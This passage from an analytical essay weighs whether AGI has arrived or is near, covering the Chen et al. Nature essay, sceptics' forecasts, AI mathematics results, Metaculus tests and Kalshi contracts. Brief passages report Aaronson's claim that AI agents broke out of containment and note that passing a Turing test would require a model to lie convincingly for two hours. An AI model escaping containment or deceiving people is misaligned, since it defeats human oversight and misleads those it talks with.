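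Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argued that the standard for AGI was being lowered. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, written with Davis, Marcus (2023) accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of "an epic act of goal-post shifting". A year earlier, he had set out criteria for AGI after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, whom he credits with helping to coin the term. (Scientific American traces it to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997.) The models of 2023 fell well short of those criteria. They couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. By Marcus and Davis's account, even Legg, who is generally more optimistic about AI than they are, agreed that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay had lowered the bar.

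Marcus and Davis also deny that a wide range of uses amounts to general intelligence. Graphics chips built for video games turned out to be good for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency, but nobody calls them AGI. This comparison is weaker than the complaint about standards, because a graphics chip needs a programmer for each new use, while a language model can often take on a new task from a sentence of plain English.

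Their examples of failure are now outdated, but they were right about the standard. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig appealed to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence" and didn't identify an earlier definition of AGI that the models had met. Two people who had helped establish the term meant something more demanding. So as of 2023, AI was not general by one of the most important older standards.

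Later versions of the argument use similar reasoning about much stronger models. In January 2026 the writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), declared that AGI was here because "general" is the key word in the term. Developers trained language models for a purpose, as they had every earlier AI, but in his view the method and scale of that training unexpectedly produced something general. A forum post, *AGI is Here*, argues that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 meet a short list of criteria. The most contentious criterion is that a model be "flexible enough to meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". This is much easier to meet than the LEAP definition, which requires a system to outperform highly skilled professionals rather than just attempt the tasks. The post concedes that these models aren't AGI in the way people expected.

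Business figures have made the claim too, with less argument. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) quoted the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies buy. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the consultancy Forrester published *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester's scoring doesn't quite support the headline, since it puts Astra just over the threshold on two of three criteria, and Forrester describes the model as not yet independent.

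### The 2026 essay in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, made a more careful case in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they say a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, think like a human or surpass people. No human is perfect or masters everything, so demanding either from a machine would be a double standard.

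Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest, roughly Turing's standard, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They conclude that current models have reached the first two levels and that this is more than we ask of one another. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we credit other people with intelligence because of their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way.

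Much of the essay answers objections:

| Objection to calling language models generally intelligent | Reply by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and cognitive biases too |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
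| They form no goals of their own | An oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than a child | Someone who takes ten years to master chess can play as well as someone who takes one |
| They are not reliable or profitable enough | Speed, efficiency and profit may result from intelligence but don't define it |

These replies vary in quality, and philosophers who discussed the essay at Daily Nous objected most strongly to the ones about bodies and goals. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it biased towards humans to include tasks that involve movement. This is inconsistent, but they could fix it by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as LEAP does. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations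 and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle example doesn't answer this objection, because an oracle could be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. The reply about false memories also overlooks a practical difference. Another commenter noted that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, and her errors would probably be among those, whereas he considers a language model's errors unpredictable.

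Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejected the whole approach of judging intelligence by behaviour. A machine that looked up its answers in an enormous table, with a suitable reply for every possible typed conversation, could pass any written test yet have no intelligence. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence, and we know a good deal about how other people produce theirs, since they have brains like our own. Vannacci (2026) made a related point in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Engineers designed language models to predict text, and he thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to understanding.

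Maudlin's example does show that good answers can't be conclusive proof of intelligence. Vannacci's position is harder to defend. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine that people had built and understood could pass, however capable it was. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would seem to count against humans. It looks a lot like the reasoning of the observer in Turing's report who stops seeing intelligence once he has found the rules. Bergen denies that the explanation is complete, and says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

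However, this dispute matters less for timelines than the last row of the table. All the forecasting definitions concern what a system can do, so a machine with no understanding could satisfy LEAP's definition if it did the work well and cheaply enough. Chen and colleagues set aside efficiency and profitability as irrelevant to intelligence, while LEAP's definition has a cost limit and compares the system with professionals at the 90th percentile. A reader could accept every reply in the essay and still expect AGI in LEAP's sense around 2050. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the essay, similarly objects to its shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because "AGI" brings to mind Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and is often used interchangeably with "superintelligence". The blog post argues that AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another, because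 human-level intelligence is a mixture of different abilities.

### Disagreement as a sign that AGI is near

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that when informed people can't agree on whether AGI exists, their disagreement may itself be evidence that it is near. The post compares this to planning a trip. Friends who live far from New York can easily agree to take a holiday there, but as the trip approaches, they start to argue about whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which show to see. By the time they are standing in Times Square, "Let's go to New York" has lost its meaning. The post suggests that "AGI" has lost its meaning for the same reason.

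One commenter replied that people disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, so by this logic it must be upon us. A defender of the argument answered that the Second Coming is so vague that it might as well have happened, and that some churches preach this. The critic replied that he might use "AGI" to mean AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's energy. Other people's disagreement over the word would then give him no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon.

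The defender's best response was to put the argument in terms of probability. Let *p* be the probability of AGI before one hears about the disagreement. Let *V* be the probability of such a disagreement if AGI hasn't arrived, divided by its probability if AGI has. Bayes' rule then gives

P(AGI, given the disagreement) = 1 / (1 + *V* × (1 − *p*) / *p*).

Someone who starts with a 10% probability that AGI exists should move to about 53% if disagreement is ten times as likely once AGI exists (*V* = 0.1), but only to 18% if it is twice as likely (*V* = 0.5). If disagreement is equally likely either way, she should stay at 10%. The defender assumes that *V* is small, reasoning that hardly anyone argues about whether an event has happened while it is clearly still far off.

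This argument is stronger than the Second Coming joke makes it seem, because it concerns disagreement about whether AGI has *arrived*. Disagreement about what the word means is much older, and we can infer very little from it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, when hardly anyone thought AGI had arrived.

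But *V* is probably not small, because companies would have reasons to argue about the word "AGI" whether or not AGI existed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes "AGI" as a term that spread through marketing and fundraising before it had testable content, and finds that the leading developers each use a definition suited to their own plans. Contracts also depend on the word. Scientific American reports that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declares AGI and a panel of experts confirms it.

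Someone who has already taken current models' abilities into account also learns almost nothing more about timelines from the disagreement over AGI. Both sides can see that these models converse fluently and solve expert problems but are unreliable in ways that a good employee isn't. Such systems would provoke an argument about AGI whether the remaining gaps took two years to close or forty.

The defender also conceded that the inference applies to the average meaning of the word. It applies to a stricter definition only to the extent that the definition is close to that average. LEAP's definition is much stricter than the one in *AGI is Here*, so the disagreement is weak evidence about LEAP's date even if *V* is small.

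Helen Toner makes the observation more cautiously. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes her as writing that the best systems are now inside a "fuzzy conceptual cloud" of things resembling AGI, having met some people's definitions while falling well short of others'. Google DeepMind's scale, for example, places the leading language models at "Emerging AGI". No company has yet released a system that reaches "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Toner concludes only that the term has become less useful, and the observation doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

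The cloud could be very wide. AI had entered it by 2023, when two respected computer scientists, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, announced that AGI, as they defined it, was here. The Metaculus date of 2030 is 7 years after that, LEAP's conditional date of 2050 is 27 years after, and the AI researchers' date of 2116 for the full automation of labour is 93 years after.

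## The case that neither forecasts nor moving goalposts show AGI is near

Most sceptics accept that forecasts have moved earlier and that people stop counting abilities as intelligence once machines have them, but they deny that we can learn much from either about when AGI will arrive. They make two independent arguments. The first is that nobody has a tested method for predicting AGI's arrival, so the published dates are guesses. The second is that today's systems lack abilities that any general intelligence needs, and that making the systems bigger won't supply them.

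### Guesses without a tested model

After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check AGI forecasters this way, because AGI is a single event that hasn't happened. Sarma and colleagues list this first among the calibration problems in their April 2026 review for RAND. They also cite an older study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who examined 95 predictions about AI timelines and found the experts' dates "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

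Formal models still contain a lot of guesswork. Cotra's 2020 forecast, for example, used the human brain's computing power as a reference point for how much AI would need. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can move the forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues add that a single team or person usually builds each influential model, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors.

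One recent model, from the AI Futures Project, was tested and badly underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic. Sceptics can fairly ask why anyone should trust the same group's dates for 2027. But because the model underestimated the speed-up, its error is hard to use as evidence for later dates.

Forecasting platforms have good records on other questions, most of which settle within a few years. A question such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a known exam by a given date has a fixed test, a recent trend and a deadline. When AGI will arrive is a much vaguer question, and people who do well on the first kind may do badly on it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some evidence of this. Superforecasters and subject experts debated the risks of AI for months, and Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially at the end, so at least one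 group's skill must have been a poor guide to the answer.

Forecasters also read each other's work, and a simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by 10 years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by only one year. But if any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is wrong by about seven years. The general formula for *n* forecasters with correlation *ρ* is

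typical error of the average = 10 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*),

so going from 100 forecasters to a million would barely help.

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues rate the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, partly because independent methods agree on it. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers have all watched the same product releases, so their methods are less independent than the rating implies.

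Casual readers also see a biased sample, because a prediction of AGI by 2027 is more exciting to repeat than one for the 2080s. The superforecasters in the tournament, who answered in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and put the 50% point at 2081. Those numbers are out of date, but they show what a reader can miss by following only the most publicized forecasts. Surveying a whole group, as AI Impacts and LEAP do, helps correct this bias. Their dates of 2047 and 2050 are later than the famous ones, but still within the working lives of people now starting their careers. So selection helps explain why 2027 gets so much attention, but correcting for it doesn't make AGI look remote.

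These criticisms justify a wide spread of dates, but sceptics sometimes wrongly treat them as evidence for a late date. In late 2025 one critic, writing for an effective altruism audience, called all AGI forecasts guesses and then put the chance of AGI before 2033 at significantly less than 0.1%. The critic admitted that this number was no more rigorous than anyone else's, but it is far more confident than most. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023, for example, gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. Someone who thinks nobody can forecast AGI has little basis for ruling it out so firmly.

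The critic also argued that AGI requires new fundamental science, and that no science has gone from that stage to working engineering in seven years. If this is right, a very low number makes more sense. But this argument is about what current AI lacks and has nothing to do with how people make forecasts.

### Abilities that scale may not supply

Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text, train it further by rewarding success at tasks, and then release it with its internal settings (its weights) fixed. Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, think this approach leaves out something essential. LeCun believes language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts also thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

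**Learning from few examples.** A child can pick up a new game in a few rounds, while a language model needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The best evidence against the sceptics on this point comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that François Chollet and colleagues built to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. So models can infer a new rule from a handful of examples, at least in a format they have practised.

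Sceptics can reply that finding a rule is easier than forming a new concept, as an alignment researcher argued in a 2023 essay on AGI timelines. On this view, a model can combine its concepts in new ways but, unlike people, can't rework them to fit an unfamiliar setting. When a person talks fluently about a branch of mathematics, we infer that she has an intuitive grasp of the underlying objects. We can't infer the same about a language model, because developers train it on tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. METR's November 2026 results fit part of this argument, since public models did worse on work that required judgement.

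A model with fixed weights doesn't learn on the job as an employee does, unless someone retrains it or it keeps notes that it can consult later. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure gaps like this by scoring models on ten components of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the most serious weaknesses.

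Whether this gap delays AGI depends on how well the workarounds perform. Good notes would probably let an AI accountant handle a new client, but it is much less clear that notes could replace the intuition a scientist builds over ten years on one problem. LEAP's definition covers both occupations but requires an AI to do only 90% of the tasks in each.

**Acting reliably in new situations.** If a system gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job, it will succeed only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). This is why a model can do very well in a demonstration and still be too unreliable for a real job. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step would raise its success rate to 90%, so a system could quickly become useful without gaining any new kind of ability.

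The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a good example of unreliability outside the laboratory in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, blocked many intersections. The cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human, and so many requests came at once that the humans fell behind. Waymo replied that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, and said it would give them more information about power cuts. That should fix this failure, but sceptics worry that engineers have to discover each new kind of surprise and then prepare the cars for it, whereas a human driver would usually improvise.

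The 2023 essay also responds to a popular argument for early AGI. The argument is that companies are increasing the computing power behind AI much faster than in earlier decades, so they are quickly passing through the amounts that might be enough, and the chance of success in any given year should be unusually high. According to the essay, this reasoning holds only if every necessary input is growing. If AGI also needs new ideas about intelligence, and these come from a few exceptional thinkers, more chips won't produce them much faster.

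One reply is that AI could help produce the ideas. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger sceptical position, that current systems can't invent the designs that would replace them. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't refute this position, because it covers only well-specified tasks. But the position is becoming harder to defend as AI does more of the research.

### What the sceptics forecast

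People often quote sceptics without their dates, which makes them sound more united than they are.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Around the start of 2026 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI in "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer | October 2024 |
| Author of the alignment essay | 3–10% within about 10 to 15 years, median around 2075 | 2023 |
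| Critic writing for effective altruists | Well under 0.1% before 2033 | Late 2025 |
| Brooks | No AGI date, but no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048 | 2018, retained in 2026 |

LeCun's decade ends in 2034, close to the Metaculus median as of June 2026. Marcus rules out only two years, so AGI in 2028 wouldn't contradict him. Even the alignment researcher whose median is half a century away gives AGI a small but serious chance by the late 2030s, under a demanding definition that requires AGI to transform the world as humanity has. Only the critic who gave 0.1% treats AGI in the next several years as practically impossible. One could agree with Marcus and LeCun about what language models lack and still think governments should prepare for AGI in the 2030s.

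Brooks has tracked his predictions in public since 2018, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he keeps several that bear on general intelligence. He expects no AI before 2030 to have an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, meaning that no day repeats another, which is close to the complaint about continual learning. He also expects no robot before 2050 to understand people as a six-year-old does.

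These predictions give "no earlier than" dates, so they are wrong only if something happens early. If dog-like robots never arrive, the 2048 prediction still counts as correct. Brooks also marked some predictions as correct up to 18 months before their dates, because he saw no realistic chance of the event happening in time. That seems reasonable for the cases he chose, such as robots that care for the elderly. He thinks his predictions were a little too optimistic overall. His record is good evidence that people exaggerate how soon robots will reach the market, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

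### Mathematics and the predictions that failed

Sceptics' worst mistakes of the past two years were about mathematics. In the spring of 2025 they could cite a new set of problems on which the best model scored 25% and every other model under 5%. A few months later, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Fortune, 2026). Olympiad problems have known answers, so sceptics could still say that research was different. Then in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the distances between points in a plane.

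There were sensible reasons not to draw broad conclusions from one result. *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, complains that OpenAI ran no controls. OpenAI had probably tried many open problems before solving one, the problem might have been unusually easy, and an older model might have solved it with better prompting. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), mathematicians were also asking whether Erdős's problems in general suited AI for some special reason. If they did, success on them wouldn't carry over to the rest of mathematics.

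By autumn these explanations no longer fit the evidence. OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers in October. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of an 1859 conjecture central to the study of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old solved with an AI system she ran from her laptop. One lucky search can't account for all these results. Better prompting might account for some of them, but that would mean existing models were stronger than people had realised, which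 doesn't support the sceptics' case.

Many experts had also expected this to take much longer. In a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI a 30% or lower chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar reward.

The proof also undermines a common description of language models. At the start of 2026 Brooks wrote that a language model gives "something that sounds like an answer" and has learned which words are likely to follow, rather than facts about the world. But sounding right is not enough to get 17.4 million lines past a proof checker. A checker does let a model try many times and discard its failures, which fits Brooks's prediction that developers would surround useful language models with mechanisms to keep them under control. That prediction has held up better than his account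 of what the models know.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AI did it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have finished without him. The proof is about 250,000 pages long, and nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it. Marcus concludes that AGI hasn't arrived, since AGI wouldn't have needed the mathematician. This is a good argument against the claim that AGI is here but a weak one against the claim that it is near, because AI that needs an expert's guidance on one of the hardest problems in mathematics could still be only a few years from AGI.

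His better argument is that the success may not spread to other fields. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) writes that OpenAI's system could be a real step towards AGI or could have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answer. He complains that outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also sees a gap. He told The Washington Post (2026) in June that the models' weakness was understanding why mathematicians do what they do, and that the models "don't have broader agendas". Whether the success will spread is probably the most important open question between the two sides, because most jobs have no equivalent of a proof checker.

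Some sceptics would rather name a new test than admit that they were wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed to start worrying about AI taking over the world once AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems, even Millennium Prize Problems. He says that both have now happened, and he has no patience with people who respond by waiting for the next milestone. This is a stronger charge than most complaints about moving goalposts, because Aaronson's colleagues described these warning signs in advance. But the signs were a standard for when to take the danger seriously, not a definition of AGI, so people who used to hold that standard should be more worried without necessarily expecting AGI soon.

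A second failure concerns the pace of progress. Around the start of 2026, Marcus wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic was already speeding up. Marcus could still be right about scale, since METR doesn't attribute the acceleration to training compute. But anyone who took his remark to mean that progress would slow was wrong.

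### The predictions that still stand

Marcus's prediction of no AGI in 2026 looks likely to hold, with a few weeks of the year left. No released system meets the LEAP definition, and none has passed the Metaculus tests. The prediction had a real chance of being wrong, because in February 2025 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026.

The sceptics have also been right about robots. In mid-2026 Brooks knew of no robot that could dependably help an old person out of bed, and no laboratory demonstration of one that could get around an ordinary cluttered home. He knows how difficult homes are because one of his companies has sold 55 million cleaning robots. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, HLMI can't arrive before then, and the Metaculus question might not resolve by then either, though LEAP's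 date for desk work wouldn't change.

Finally, the sceptics were right that AI would not quickly transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues found in April 2026 that the gains researchers had measured on particular tasks had not appeared in aggregate economic statistics. AI had minimal effects on the Danish labour market through early 2024. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. All of this evidence predates the strongest current models, so it can't rule out larger effects in late 2026. METR has since measured small speed-ups for programmers.

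Brooks expects the wait to be long. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies which reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. ChatGPT did reach 100 million users within two months, much faster than his examples, but signing up for a chatbot is easier than reorganising a company around one.

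But the missing economic effects are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because large effects should come late even if abilities improve steadily. If AI instantly did the tasks that fill 20% of a worker's day, she could produce at most 25% more, since the other 80% would still take as long. If it did 50% of her work, she could produce twice as much, and at 95% she could produce twenty times as much. Most of the gain comes with the last few tasks, the ones the sceptics say AI can't do.

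Impressive research may not affect output soon either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 papers. One contains a method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but it improves on the standard method by far too little to matter in practice. He expected some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understood them.

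## Do market prices and platform medians say when AGI will arrive?

The Metaculus median is a forecast of when AI will pass a particular list of tests, though the first argument for short timelines relies on it as a date for AGI. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, bet on whether a company will *announce* that it has AGI, which is further removed from AGI itself. Bond investors don't bet on AGI, but some economists think interest rates reflect their expectations about it, and those expectations look much less dramatic.

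### What a system must do to settle the Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two AGI questions. Matthew Barnett's question about "general AI" supplies the date of April 2030. An older and supposedly easier one comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Each question sets four tests, and a single system has to pass all four:

| | "Weakly general" question | "General AI" question |
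|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Better than 75% of students on the SAT maths section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 90% of interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer |
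| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The conversation tests could delay recognition of a system that is far ahead of people in every useful respect. Companies train their models to admit that they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could probably identify the machine by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a refusal. To pass, a model would have to lie convincingly for two hours, and a developer would have to build it to do so. Someone would also have to hold the test. Some traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market that depends on a similar test, knew of none scheduled, except perhaps one in 2029 to settle a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Another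 trader pointed to an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes.

The SAT test has a similar flaw. AI companies don't publish what they train on, but they have very likely used more than ten SAT exams, which the rule forbids if read literally. It could therefore disqualify even a model that can do research mathematics.

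The model car is more of an obstacle, because robots lag well behind language models. But Metaculus requires only one successful demonstration, whereas Brooks's forecast that robot hands will remain poor beyond 2036 concerns robots in everyday use. A laboratory robot that builds one kit after many failures could therefore meet the Metaculus requirement long before Brooks's forecast is proved wrong.

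The general AI question can also resolve without anyone running the tests. Either a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses is enough. The official date is then the day the system's abilities first became public, even if the judgement comes years later. The tests are stricter than most people's idea of AGI in some places, but the procedure for settling the question is looser than the tests. A forecaster has to guess how the tests and the procedure will together affect the outcome, and her guess affects the date as much as her view of the technology does.

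Despite the names, a system could even be "general" without being "weakly general", because only the easier question includes an Atari game.

### Why the "weakly general" date kept slipping

By early 2026 AI had reportedly passed most of the weakly general tests, with *Montezuma's Revenge* the main exception. The forecast date had nonetheless been moving away:

| Date of forecast | Median date for a weakly general system | Time left |
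|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | 19 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 years |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | 13 months |

For a year and a half, the forecast date for the milestone stayed about two years away. The date slipped mostly because months passed without a qualifying system, which also helped push back the general AI date. In September 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify by January 10, 2026, and a 75% chance by May 2030. By June 2026, about a third of their probability was on dates that had already passed. Rescaling the rest gives a median of late 2028 or the first half of 2029, depending on how one spreads the probability within each interval. The actual median in June 2026 was earlier than that, so forecasters had become slightly more optimistic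 about the remaining years, even though the median date had slipped by more than a year.

The Atari game accounts for some of the wait. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player explores a temple full of traps and can go a long time without scoring, which makes the game hard for a program that learns from points. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. In March 2021 the median forecast was October 2025. By November it was April 2026, so this date, too, got little closer and was still about four and a half years away.

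But the game can't be the whole explanation. In the autumn of 2025, forecasters expected AI to meet a half-hour limit on the game about 18 months before they expected a weakly general system, which is allowed 100 hours. Some of the gap may be because different people answered the two questions (62 on the Atari question, about 1,700 on the other). The requirement that one system do everything is probably a bigger factor. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of both the Atari game and the "unified system" rule. A specialised program that masters the game doesn't count unless it can also chat and sit the SAT, and a company has little to gain from teaching its flagship model a 1984 game and documenting the result for a forecasting site.

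If this is right, the median date moved later partly because nobody was trying to pass the test, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do.

Between June 20 and July 26, 2026, the Metaculus median for a weakly general system moved from June 2028 to September 2027. The implied probability of one by September 2027 rose from roughly 38% to 50%, assuming June's forecast was spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median. The question gained 65 comments in those five weeks, compared with 52 in the previous eight months, so new or returning users may have moved the median as much as regulars changing their minds.

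By late July, the general AI date had also moved, to November 2030. Most of its return from 2033 to Metaculus's current date of April 2030 therefore happened more than three months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment and the AI Futures Project's response to it can explain at most the remaining seven-month change in the forecast date. This slightly eases the worry that everyone's forecast depends on one redacted document.

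Metaculus's lists of "key factors" are weak evidence of why its users think what they do. In October 2025, the second most popular factor on the weakly general AI question, with 22 votes, was an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna.

### Contracts that pay on an announcement

Kalshi's main AGI contracts don't depend on any test. One pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a crypto wallet's page about the contract, gives the entire rule in one sentence and names OpenAI as the only source for the outcome. The contract traded at 44% in early April 2026 and about 45% in mid-June. In early April, an announcement before 2028 was priced at 26% and one before 2027 at 15%.

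A second contract pays if any company makes such an announcement, and in June 2026 it traded much higher, at about 70% for an announcement before 2030. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires the company to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't qualify. "Company" includes any public company, and any private one that at least two outlets on a long list of news sources have covered. The claim doesn't have to be true or even plausible, so a well-known start-up seeking publicity could settle the contract with a press release.

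A price like this does little to constrain the date of AGI. Suppose the chance of AGI before 2030 under a strict definition, such as LEAP's, is only 10%, and that some company would certainly announce it. The overall chance of an announcement is still 70% if there is a 67% chance that some company claims AGI when none has built it (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.7). Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could therefore buy this contract at 60 cents and expect a profit. A company might also build AGI and have reasons to deny it.

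Nvidia's Jensen Huang has shown how loosely executives use the term "AGI". According to Keegan's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interviewer asked him in March 2026 how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang answered "I think it's now", and then explained that the company might be an app that a few billion people used briefly before it went out of business. In September he declared on X that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved AGI. That probably wouldn't satisfy Kalshi's rule either, because the rule requires a company to claim the achievement for itself. A nearly identical statement from OpenAI would have settled both contracts.

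The prices for different years also look strange as a forecast of technology. In early June, Solflare showed the any-company contract at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices imply that if no company has announced AGI by the start of 2030, the chance that one does so that year is only 7% (2 of the remaining 29 points). Yet Metaculus users think the technology will be about ready in 2030. Traders may believe that any company willing to make the claim will make it soon. Or the later contracts may sell at a bigger discount because they tie up money for longer.

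### What a price of 45 cents implies

Take the OpenAI contract at 45 cents in mid-June 2026. A buyer may have to wait three and a half years for her dollar. If government bonds pay 4% a year, her 45 cents would otherwise grow to

0.45 × 1.04^3.5 ≈ 0.52,

so she should buy only if she puts the chance of an announcement above 52%. It is tempting to conclude that the market's real estimate is 52%, but this looks at only one side of the trade. The person who bets against an announcement pays 55 cents, which would have grown to 63 cents in bonds. She should take the bet only if she thinks the chance of *no* announcement is above 63%, which means a chance of an announcement below 37%. Anyone whose estimate falls between 37% and 52% does better to stay out. The price is thus compatible with a range of beliefs 15 points wide, and nothing in the price itself shows where in that range the typical trader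 sits. (The upper end is a bit too high, because an early announcement would pay the buyer early.)

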